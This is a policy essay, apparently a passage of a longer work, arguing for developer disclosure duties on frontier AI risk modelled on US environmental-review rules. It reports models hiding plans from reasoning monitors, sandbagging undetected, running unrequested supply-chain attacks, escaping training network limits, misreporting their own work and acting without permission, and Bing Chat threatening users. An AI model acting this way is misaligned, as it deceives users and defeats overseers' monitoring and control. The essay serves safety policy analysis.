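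Evaluation awareness is the most doubtful case. A developer can spend more on realistic tests, but may have to do so again for each generation of models. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, studies what happens inside a model rather than relying only on its behaviour. If that research produced a reliable way to tell whether a model was behaving well only because it had recognised a test, the missing fact would become incomplete information.

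## What do AI developers do when tests leave the risk open?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and used the protections it had designed for a more dangerous model. OpenAI has since made similar decisions. Developers have also tried to measure the worst a model could do by removing its safeguards or training it to be harmful. OpenAI now wants its staff to argue in writing that a training run is safe before they continue it.

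### Treating the model as dangerous

Anthropic's policy in 2025 set a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use such a weapon. The policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models past the threshold. It also required them for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so a model with inconclusive test results needed the same protections.

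According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. When Anthropic released the model, it was still working out whether these improvements would significantly help a real novice. It observed that such questions take longer to answer as models approach the threshold.

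The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and replies and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that reliably get round a model's defences. It did not try to block every isolated fact, such as the formula for a nerve agent, because experts had told it that most of the danger lay in long, repeated exchanges. It also offered rewards to outsiders who found jailbreaks, and limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the model, so that a thief would take longer to copy it. Anthropic could remove these protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

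Anthropic's policy still required it to determine, using tests, that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. It could therefore be cautious about the lower threshold only if it was confident that the model had not reached the next one.

In July 2025 OpenAI took the same approach to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was taking a precaution. It trained the agent to refuse more requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, kept classifiers and a second, reasoning monitor running constantly, and set up a process for dealing with users who broke the rules.

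These decisions come close to meeting the conditions under which maximin is reasonable, because the companies gave up little by assuming the worst. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic wasted what it called a moderate amount of computing power and blocked some innocent biology questions. Neither company had to cancel a launch. Companies give up more by being cautious when the safeguards aren't ready, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

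### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal.

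On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent. In a later update that month, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

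The missing facts were incomplete information, and OpenAI obtained enough of them in 25 days to decide the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI rated it Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

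The rating did not prevent the release because OpenAI was now relying on safeguards rather than on Astra being incapable of serious attacks. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other protections would have to catch the requests Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

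The evidence about safeguards also had gaps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its visible reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When OpenAI had Astra deliberately underperform in tests, the monitors did not catch it. OpenAI notes that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise respected restrictions better than its predecessor. By 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release began, OpenAI had also updated some of the alignment tests and added Astra's new results to its system card (OpenAI, 2026).

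Precautionary classification is stricter than CEQ's 1978 and 1986 rules in one respect, because under Anthropic's policy uncertainty about a risk was enough to require extra protection. CEQ's rules allowed an agency to describe a possible disaster and then approve the project unchanged.

But it gives the public less information than a worst-case analysis would. Under the 1978 rule, Anthropic would have had to describe what an attacker might achieve with Opus 4 and indicate how likely that was. Anthropic kept its specific threat scenarios secret to avoid encouraging attackers. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy leaves readers unable to judge how much harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. Both companies did better on the first three steps of the 1986 rule. They disclosed the gap, explained why it mattered and summarised some of their evidence, but they did much less to evaluate the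 harm that might still occur, which was the fourth step.

### Testing the most harmful version

Classifiers help little once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can run the model without the classifiers or train it to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall it. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company published the model's weights in August 2025.

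*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, calls this "malicious fine-tuning". The researchers trained gpt-oss further on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve practice hacking challenges. They then compared the altered model with others on tests of dangerous capabilities.

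The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not substantially more. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The gpt-oss study is much better than testing only the version of a model that refuses harmful requests, but it does not set an upper limit on the danger. Suppose researchers try 20 ways of training a model to be harmful, and the best scores 60 out of 100. This shows that an attacker could reach at least 60, but someone with better data or a new method might reach 75. Collman, Rogero and Brewer object in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers often treat a test score as the most a model can do when it is the least. The phrase "worst known case", which they quote from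 OpenAI's 2023 policy, would describe the gpt-oss study more accurately than "worst-case" does.

OpenAI's researchers had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so they probably came close to what most people could have done with gpt-oss that summer. They could say less about what people would do with it later. The comparison with o3 also depends on whether OpenAI rated o3 correctly, and that rating came from tests too.

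The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, under pessimistic conditions with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other organisations rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task's permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

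OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed decoy targets nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and that Astra never did.

Both results can be right. The Institute counted completed attacks, while OpenAI counted attempts, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. The situations also differed, and OpenAI had designed its test after an incident that it was training its models not to repeat. But a reader who saw only one test would be wrong about which model was safer in the other. Each test samples bad situations, and neither shows how Astra would behave in the worst one.

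The Institute's 29.2 percent is the chance of an attack once the classifiers are off and the model is in that situation, so it is also not the probability that the 1978 rule asked for. Suppose one real task in 100,000 resembles the simulation, and the safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks. There would then be about three attacks per 100 million tasks. The one in 100,000 and the 99 percent are invented, and a developer would need real estimates of both to tell the public how likely an attack was.

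These tests suit the 1986 rule better, because they provide scientific evidence about a severe harm where there was little before. With them, a developer could also have met the 1978 rule without guesswork. The Fifth Circuit wanted evidence to support the Army Corps' account of a wrecked supertanker, and a simulated attack can provide that kind of evidence. Someone would still have to trace the damage from the compromised software to the hospitals or power companies that use it.

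### Arguing that the model is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers have long written them in other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for a developer to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they support its conclusion.

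*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three usual arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. For the model that might help someone grow a virus, the company's week of questions is too weak to support the first. The third hardly applies, since the danger comes from the user, so the company would have to argue that its filter works.

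Suppose the filter blocks 95 percent of attempts to get forbidden help. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who makes 50 attempts has a 92 percent chance of getting through at least once. A good safety case would therefore need evidence that repeated attempts fail for the same reason, or that the company notices and bans the user before one succeeds. Writing out the argument shows that it relies on one of these assumptions, which would be easy to miss in a list of test scores.

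On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, eight days after a model in training got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for training can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each more capable model behaves in ways that are hard to predict.

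Under the guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and stop training if set limits are exceeded. They should also attack their own isolated environments to find gaps, and keep records that neither a model nor an employee can later change. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

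By 18 November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. It has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

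Unlike a launch review, a review during training would have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the company would have needed a safety case to keep training it. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the company would need other reviews to cover how staff and customers use a model.

A safety case is more demanding than an EIS because it has to support a conclusion. A developer that could only report a risk of serious harm, as the Forest Service did with the deer, would fail to make its case. The drawback is that the developer writing it sets out to prove the system is safe. The 1986 rule required agencies to include responsible opposing views. OpenAI's managers can veto a run, but they all work for the company, and the reported guidelines don't require it to publish their objections.

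### What the policies promise

Most large developers have published a policy on when they would hold back a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Meta, for example, says it will stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it can't reduce the danger.

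Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, rated the same twelve companies' policies less generously, using 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the highest-scoring policy on each criterion would have scored 51 percent. The researchers scored whether each commitment appeared in the policy, not whether the company kept it, so a low score does not show that a company's actual work was poor.

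The gap between these two accounts comes largely from the wording of the promises. Many companies say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and often it isn't clear who decides. All twelve scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero for promising to look for dangers they had not already listed. Vague promises also weaken the state laws that enforce them.

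Some promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so doesn't increase the overall risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

Anthropic promises less about pausing than it did in 2023, when its policy said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues note that it later dropped this commitment, although in March 2025 it still promised to pause if a model needed ASL-3 protections that it could not provide. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety plans and regular reports on risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company also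 dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stop on their own, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, because a pause protects nobody if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the following week. But the argument makes the decision depend on what other companies do as well as on the model. If every company reasons this way, each can continue because the others have not stopped. Before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

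### Are the developers too confident?

Collman and his co-authors wrote their criticism for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed five companies' policies, dated December 2023 to March 2025. None of the policies stated how much risk should remain after safeguards or how to estimate it. The authors think this implies "unreasonable confidence" that any danger the policies leave out must be small.

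One of their examples is persuasion. Anthropic said it did not yet understand the risks of highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. It is hard to see how Anthropic could make that case about a danger it said it did not yet understand well enough.

OpenAI's framework has a related weakness. A risk must meet several criteria, including being "measurable", before OpenAI tracks it and ties safeguards to it. OpenAI puts deliberate underperformance in tests in a separate research category because it does not yet meet all of them. It makes sense to base strict rules on what a company can measure, but the least understood dangers then get the weakest commitments, a problem that CEQ's 1986 rule shared.

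The MIRI paper criticizes developers for ignoring the possibility that a test has missed a dangerous capability. Precautionary classification partly answers this criticism, because a company that uses it adds protections whenever it can't rule the capability out. However, this covers only the dangers on the company's list.

The paper also calls for developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, even if the first number is a guess. Developers would answer that their field is too young for such precision. The paper's argument is stronger for known dangers. If a company says that a novice's chance of success probably rises by between 20 and 150 percent, critics can dispute that range, and CEQ asked only for an indication of likelihood in 1978. But a figure for dangers nobody has thought of would mostly reflect the temperament of the person who chose it.

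### Holding a model back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

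The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of its own tests. It is weaker evidence of what a developer does when tests are inconclusive, because these tests produced a clear and unfavourable result. OpenAI was also already selling a better model, released less than a month earlier, and hoped to train the same base model further. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. In November OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back.

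OpenAI's training pause after the 20 September incident was closer to stopping because of uncertainty. The company had found a hole in its internet restrictions and could not be confident there were no others, so it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

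On 1 December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a limit, and the companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved. This would partly solve the problem of competitors, because a careful company would not be the only one to stop. They did not specify who would enforce the limits.

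It also depends on measuring capability the same way everywhere. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

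## Would duties modelled on environmental review work for frontier AI?

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed that public agencies review decision-making software before acquiring it, much as they review a highway before building it. The proposal was based partly on the environmental impact statement (EIS). An agency would publish details of the system, assess whom it might harm and ask the public for comments. Outside researchers could study the software once it was in use, and people could challenge a poor assessment.

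The review was meant to come before the agency committed to using the software, however it got it. The data company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office declined to renew it. This is only one case, but it suggests that disclosure alone can sometimes change a decision.

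The law professor Andrew Selbst had made a similar proposal for policing software in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017). He accepted that a mainly procedural rule would not necessarily stop a police department determined to discriminate, but he thought it would at least give the public the facts it needed to decide whether to go further.

The 2021 article *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* considers what would happen if private companies had to write these assessments. It separates two aims. One is to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design. The article predicts that this will go badly at first, because companies want to make money and avoid liability. The other is to leave a record that helps policymakers later, which can work even if some companies comply poorly.

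### What Canada's experience shows

Canada has required federal agencies to carry out algorithmic impact assessments since April 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an assessment and release the results before it puts a system into production. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The total score from the answers determines which of four impact levels applies to the system, and higher levels have stricter requirements. The department also needs a peer review for systems at level 2 or above, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. If it modifies the system significantly, it must do a new assessment, as the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains.

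A questionnaire is far quicker than an EIS, but people answering mostly multiple-choice questions are unlikely to report a danger that the form's designers didn't think of.

There is some evidence that agencies use the process. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Canada's employment, transport and veterans' departments and its national police force have assessed systems this way. But Selbst cites a press report about the defence department that raises doubts about how often agencies do the assessment when they should. A consultation paper, the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. Evidence that the assessments have made a system safer is much harder to find.

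The Canadian directive also excludes systems in test environments. A rule for AI developers with the same exclusion would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

A limited web search found no proposal to apply CEQ's rules on missing information or worst cases, the main subject of this history, to AI by name, though one may well exist. The search mostly found work on using AI in environmental review, such as Saren's *Using AI in NEPA Review* (2025), which discusses agencies using AI to help write their impact statements.

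### Why require developers to produce evidence?

AI developers have most of the information about their models, and outsiders often can't get it. Selbst argues that impact assessments are most useful in this situation, where a project's effects are unknown, the people best able to estimate them have little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, though other developers might have learned from one.

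Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use this example in arguing against waiting for proof of harm before regulating. They agree that policy needs evidence, but the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. A government that waits for better evidence without requiring anyone to produce it may wait a very long time, while developers carry on as before.

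Their answer depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, and process rules, which govern how the developer works. Scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban on a type of model, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule immediately, because the rule would reduce that ignorance.

They list 15 such measures, including registering models, assessing risks, monitoring models after release and reporting incidents. By their count, the EU had nine of these fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government AI institute. US state laws have since added several more.

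Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a design flaw, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. A cautious company will therefore discourage such emails. If the law requires every developer to record the dangers it knows of, staying silent is no longer safe, and a court can compare developers' records.

A public list of gaps would be useful even if the developer did nothing about them. If a developer disclosed that it had not tested whether its model helps untrained people in a laboratory, a virologist would know which experiment to propose or run herself. She would find little to dispute in a general statement that the model had been tested extensively for biological risk.

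This case is strongest for rules that only require paperwork. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, and they are probably right about a form that takes an afternoon to fill in. But their definition of a process rule also covers a duty to run a four-month trial before release, which has the same effect as a ban during those four months.

### How long would it take?

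The obvious objection to copying the EIS is that it is slow. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements and measures the time from an agency's first public notice to the final document.

| Final statements issued | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | 3.2 years | |
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
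| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Fifteen of the statements took between 13 and 14 years. Even if a review took only the 2024 median time, a developer could replace its best model several times before reviewers finished with the first one.

Defenders of NEPA reply that these figures describe a small minority of reviews. CEQ estimates that agencies handle about 99 percent of their reviews with a shorter EA or a categorical exclusion. The Center for Progressive Reform concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. CEQ's figures for the length of reviews include periods when work stopped, perhaps because the applicant ran out of money or changed its plans.

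This is a fair defence of NEPA, but it doesn't help much with AI. The Department of Transportation's EAs took 9.6 months on average, counting only those it both began and finished between 2021 and 2023, which leaves out the slowest. Nine months would still be very long for a review of a model. The objection is a good reason not to copy the EIS as a document, but a weaker reason to reject the duties behind it, because a developer can write down in a few days what it doesn't know.

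### Who reads the paperwork?

An agency that expects a lawsuit writes partly for the judge. According to the R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, the median length of an EIS reached 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019. It also reports that agencies that spend longer on their documents tend to win more often in court, while those with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit. An agency's lawyer who sees these figures will probably advise adding more material, although slower reviews may simply be better.

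AI could make this worse, because a developer of language models can produce as many pages as it likes at almost no cost. A page limit would help, and so would a rule that the review must begin with a list of missing information.

Federal agencies are also less afraid of losing in court than they were. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, count 32 appeals court decisions that year, of which agencies won 22 outright, lost three and had mixed results in six. A law for AI developers could leave out private lawsuits, as Illinois has done, but then it would depend on a regulator with enough staff and interest to enforce it.

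A second, opposite complaint is that the required documentation can't stop a dangerous release. NEPA never let a court block a project just because it was harmful, and a duty copied from it wouldn't either. Selbst replied in 2017 that the facts might persuade someone else to act. That requires someone with the power and enough time to act.

### Secrets, and models that keep changing

Katyal (2019) describes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* how companies use property rights in their software to keep outsiders from examining it. Courts have refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of programs that produced evidence against them. She recommends impact statements for private companies and stronger protection for whistleblowers, because an employee can reveal what a carefully written statement leaves out.

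Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed account of which dangerous tasks a model does well would help an attacker, and a list of untested defences might too. The usual solution is to publish a summary and give the full version to someone trustworthy. This protects the secret, but outsiders then have to rely on that person's judgement.

Models also change quickly, which is a separate difficulty. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) starts from the EIS but argues that AI needs documents that developers keep updating. A developer may change a model's safeguards every few weeks, and customers may connect the model to new software at any time.

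Nuclear regulators have a partial solution to repetitive reviews. When an operator applies to renew a plant's licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on a generic EIS that covers 80 environmental issues, as the D.C. Circuit (2026) explains. The Commission analyses 59 of them only once because their effects are essentially the same at every plant. Other issues need a plant-specific supplement. Even on the 59, an applicant must disclose any "new and significant information" it knows of.

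AI developers could similarly save a lot of time by writing one general analysis of, say, how attackers get round filters, and a short supplement for each model. But reactors of the same design age in fairly similar ways, while a new model may do something that no earlier model could, so a developer should need evidence before treating an issue as already settled.

### What the critics of precaution say

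Several critics object to the whole approach, even if the documents are short. Casper and colleagues quote many of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that we have "no past data to calibrate our predictions" about the risk from very advanced AI, so estimating its probability isn't meaningful. They think policymakers should not base commitments on speculation. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz would keep the existing rules until we understand AI's "marginal risks", the danger it adds to what people can already do with computers. Governor Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing an earlier California bill, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence.

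Casado's demand supports part of the case for a duty to obtain information. A trial with volunteers, like the one in Massachusetts, measures marginal risk directly. If nobody has to run one, governments may never learn what he wants them to learn first. Developers and universities have run some important trials without a law, and Casado could argue that they will run the others too. But they choose which questions to study, and a company has little reason to pay for the study most likely to embarrass it.

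Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies more to worst-case analysis. If nobody can estimate a probability, an indication of likelihood may look more reliable than it is. The policy paper *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy* makes the same complaint about environmental reviews and recommends that agencies stop modelling worst cases that have no basis in data. Supporters of the analysis can reply that leaving the harm out counts it as zero. This reply is convincing when the analyst has some evidence, such as results from an earlier model, but much less so when nobody can do more than name the danger.

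Other critics worry that a modest rule can grow into a major obstacle. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Litigating the Future* (2025) says NEPA went from "simple disclosure rule to monstrous veto point". The original duty was to write a statement, but decades of lawsuits turned it into one that could delay a railway for years. Even Xuereb, who criticises the recent cuts to NEPA in *The Price of Speed* (2026), accepts that they grew partly out of good-faith calls to build housing and public transport faster.

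Casper and colleagues answer that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because the facts persuaded people. That is true when a legislature reads the reports and passes a law, but much of NEPA's growth came through the courts. Anyone drafting an AI duty should therefore say plainly who may enforce it and what a judge may order.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. In one of the papers that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 others call for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, but they also favour a registry, testing and incident reports. Casper and colleagues object that the paper doesn't say what regulators should do about these. They also complain that five of its authors had undisclosed links to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should have known about the links, but the links don't show that the paper's argument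 is wrong.

### What would an outside checker need?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

The first level, AAL-1, matches current best practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can comment mainly on a particular system. The authors recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally impossible for now. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

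To reach the higher levels, auditors would need access to a model's internals, records of its training and of management decisions, and interviews with staff. They would also need to be independent, so the proposal would make them disclose their financial ties, stop companies from seeking out friendly auditors, and require a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a developer. It also recommends an official body to supervise the auditors.

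Paying the assessors is the hardest part. Selbst warned in 2021 that private assessors might depend on the companies they assess and try to keep a reputation for being friendly. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay, but don't claim to have solved the problem. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and these people know the most about what auditors can't see at present.

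The difference between the first two levels matters a lot for missing information. An auditor at AAL-1 can check whether a published test result is accurate, but would probably need the internal records that come with AAL-2 to discover that the company considered a test and decided against it.

Because models change, the proposal would also require each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions were no longer met. For example, an audit that relied on a working biology filter would expire if the developer replaced the filter.

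### A model duty

These arguments suggest a short rule, written for developers instead of agencies. It might read as follows.

1. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish a list of the important facts it does not know about severe harm the model might cause, and explain why each one matters. It may describe a gap in general terms if the details would help an attacker.
2. The developer must obtain a missing fact before release if the fact could change a reasonable decision about whether or how to release the model, unless the cost is unreasonable given the harm at stake. Delay counts as a cost only if the developer could not have avoided it by starting earlier.
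3. If the developer does not obtain the fact, it must describe the most severe plausible outcome and some milder ones, and indicate how likely each is. The analysis must rest on credible evidence, which may come from theory or from similar models. A lack of tests on this model is no excuse for leaving it out.
4. An independent assessor with access to the developer's internal records must check the list, the reasons for not obtaining any fact and the analysis. The assessor must publish its conclusions and say what it could not check.
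5. If the developer learns of evidence that could change the analysis, it must revise the analysis and reconsider its safeguards within 30 days. It must do the same before any significant change to the model.

The third part combines the indication of probability from CEQ's 1978 rule with the evidence standard from 1986. The fifth part takes the opposite approach to BAAJA's cut-off date for research.

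### Applying it to Heron

Suppose a company finishes a model called Heron in June and wants to release it in July. Written tests show that Heron answers questions about growing viruses well, but nobody has watched an untrained person use it in a laboratory. A trial with volunteers would cost $3 million and take four months. The company spent $4 billion developing Heron and expects it to earn $100 million a month more than the model it replaces, so the delay would also cost it $400 million.

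Under part 1, the company would have to write something like "We do not know how much Heron improves an untrained person's chance of growing a dangerous virus." This matters because the answer could affect whether the company offers Heron's full biology skills to everyone or only to laboratories it has checked. If the company chose to restrict access whatever the trial might show, and had good evidence that the restriction worked, the result would no longer be essential and it could skip the trial, so the duty gives it some incentive to be cautious.

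If the company wants a full release, the outcome depends on how the law words the cost test.

| Wording of the cost test | What the company compares | Must it run the trial first? |
|---|---|---|
| The overall cost is not exorbitant | $403 million with a $4 billion programme | Probably |
| Neither the cost nor the time is unreasonable | Four months with a launch due in July | Probably not |
| Only the price of the study counts | $3 million with a $4 billion programme | Yes |
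| The cost is reasonable given the harm | $403 million with the harm the trial might prevent | It depends on the risk |

The last wording needs some arithmetic. Suppose that if Heron greatly helps novices, a full release would do $20 billion of harm on average, and that the company would prevent all of it if it knew. A trial that never missed the danger would be worth $403 million if the chance that Heron greatly helps novices were at least about 2 percent. If the trial would miss the danger half the time, that threshold rises to about 4 percent. The assessor only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

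The sentence about avoidable delay can change the answer again. If the company could have started the trial in February on an earlier version of Heron, the $400 million no longer counts, and the trial is worth its $3 million at a chance of about one in 6,700. The company could reasonably argue that results from the February version might not apply to the finished model, so some of the delay was unavoidable. But it would have to explain why even a partial answer was not worth having.

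A drafter should also decide whose costs count. If Heron's customers buy a rival's model for four months, the company loses $400 million but the public loses much less.

Suppose the assessor accepts that the trial is too expensive. The company must then write the analysis in part 3, where the evidence standard matters most. If the law required an analysis only when credible evidence showed that Heron itself was dangerous, the company could leave part 3 blank because it hadn't run the experiment that would provide the evidence.

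The model duty doesn't allow this. The company would have to use Heron's test scores, the Massachusetts trial of older models and the views of virologists about where amateurs usually fail. The company might describe one person starting an outbreak and the more likely case of someone failing after months of work. The Massachusetts results were too imprecise to be conclusive, so the company would have to give a wide range and explain why a newer model might fall outside it.

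Without an evidence standard, critics could also demand a chapter on Heron inventing a virus worse than any in nature. Under the model duty, the company would include that chapter only if theory or results from similar models made the scenario credible. Otherwise, it would list the question as a gap under part 1.

The assessor then reads the company's records and finds a February memo in which two employees proposed the trial. A manager had rejected the proposal because the results wouldn't be ready before launch. The memo is good evidence that the company could have avoided much of the delay, so the assessor reverses its view on cost. The company now has to run the trial or restrict Heron's biology skills. An assessor who saw only the published documents would have missed the memo.

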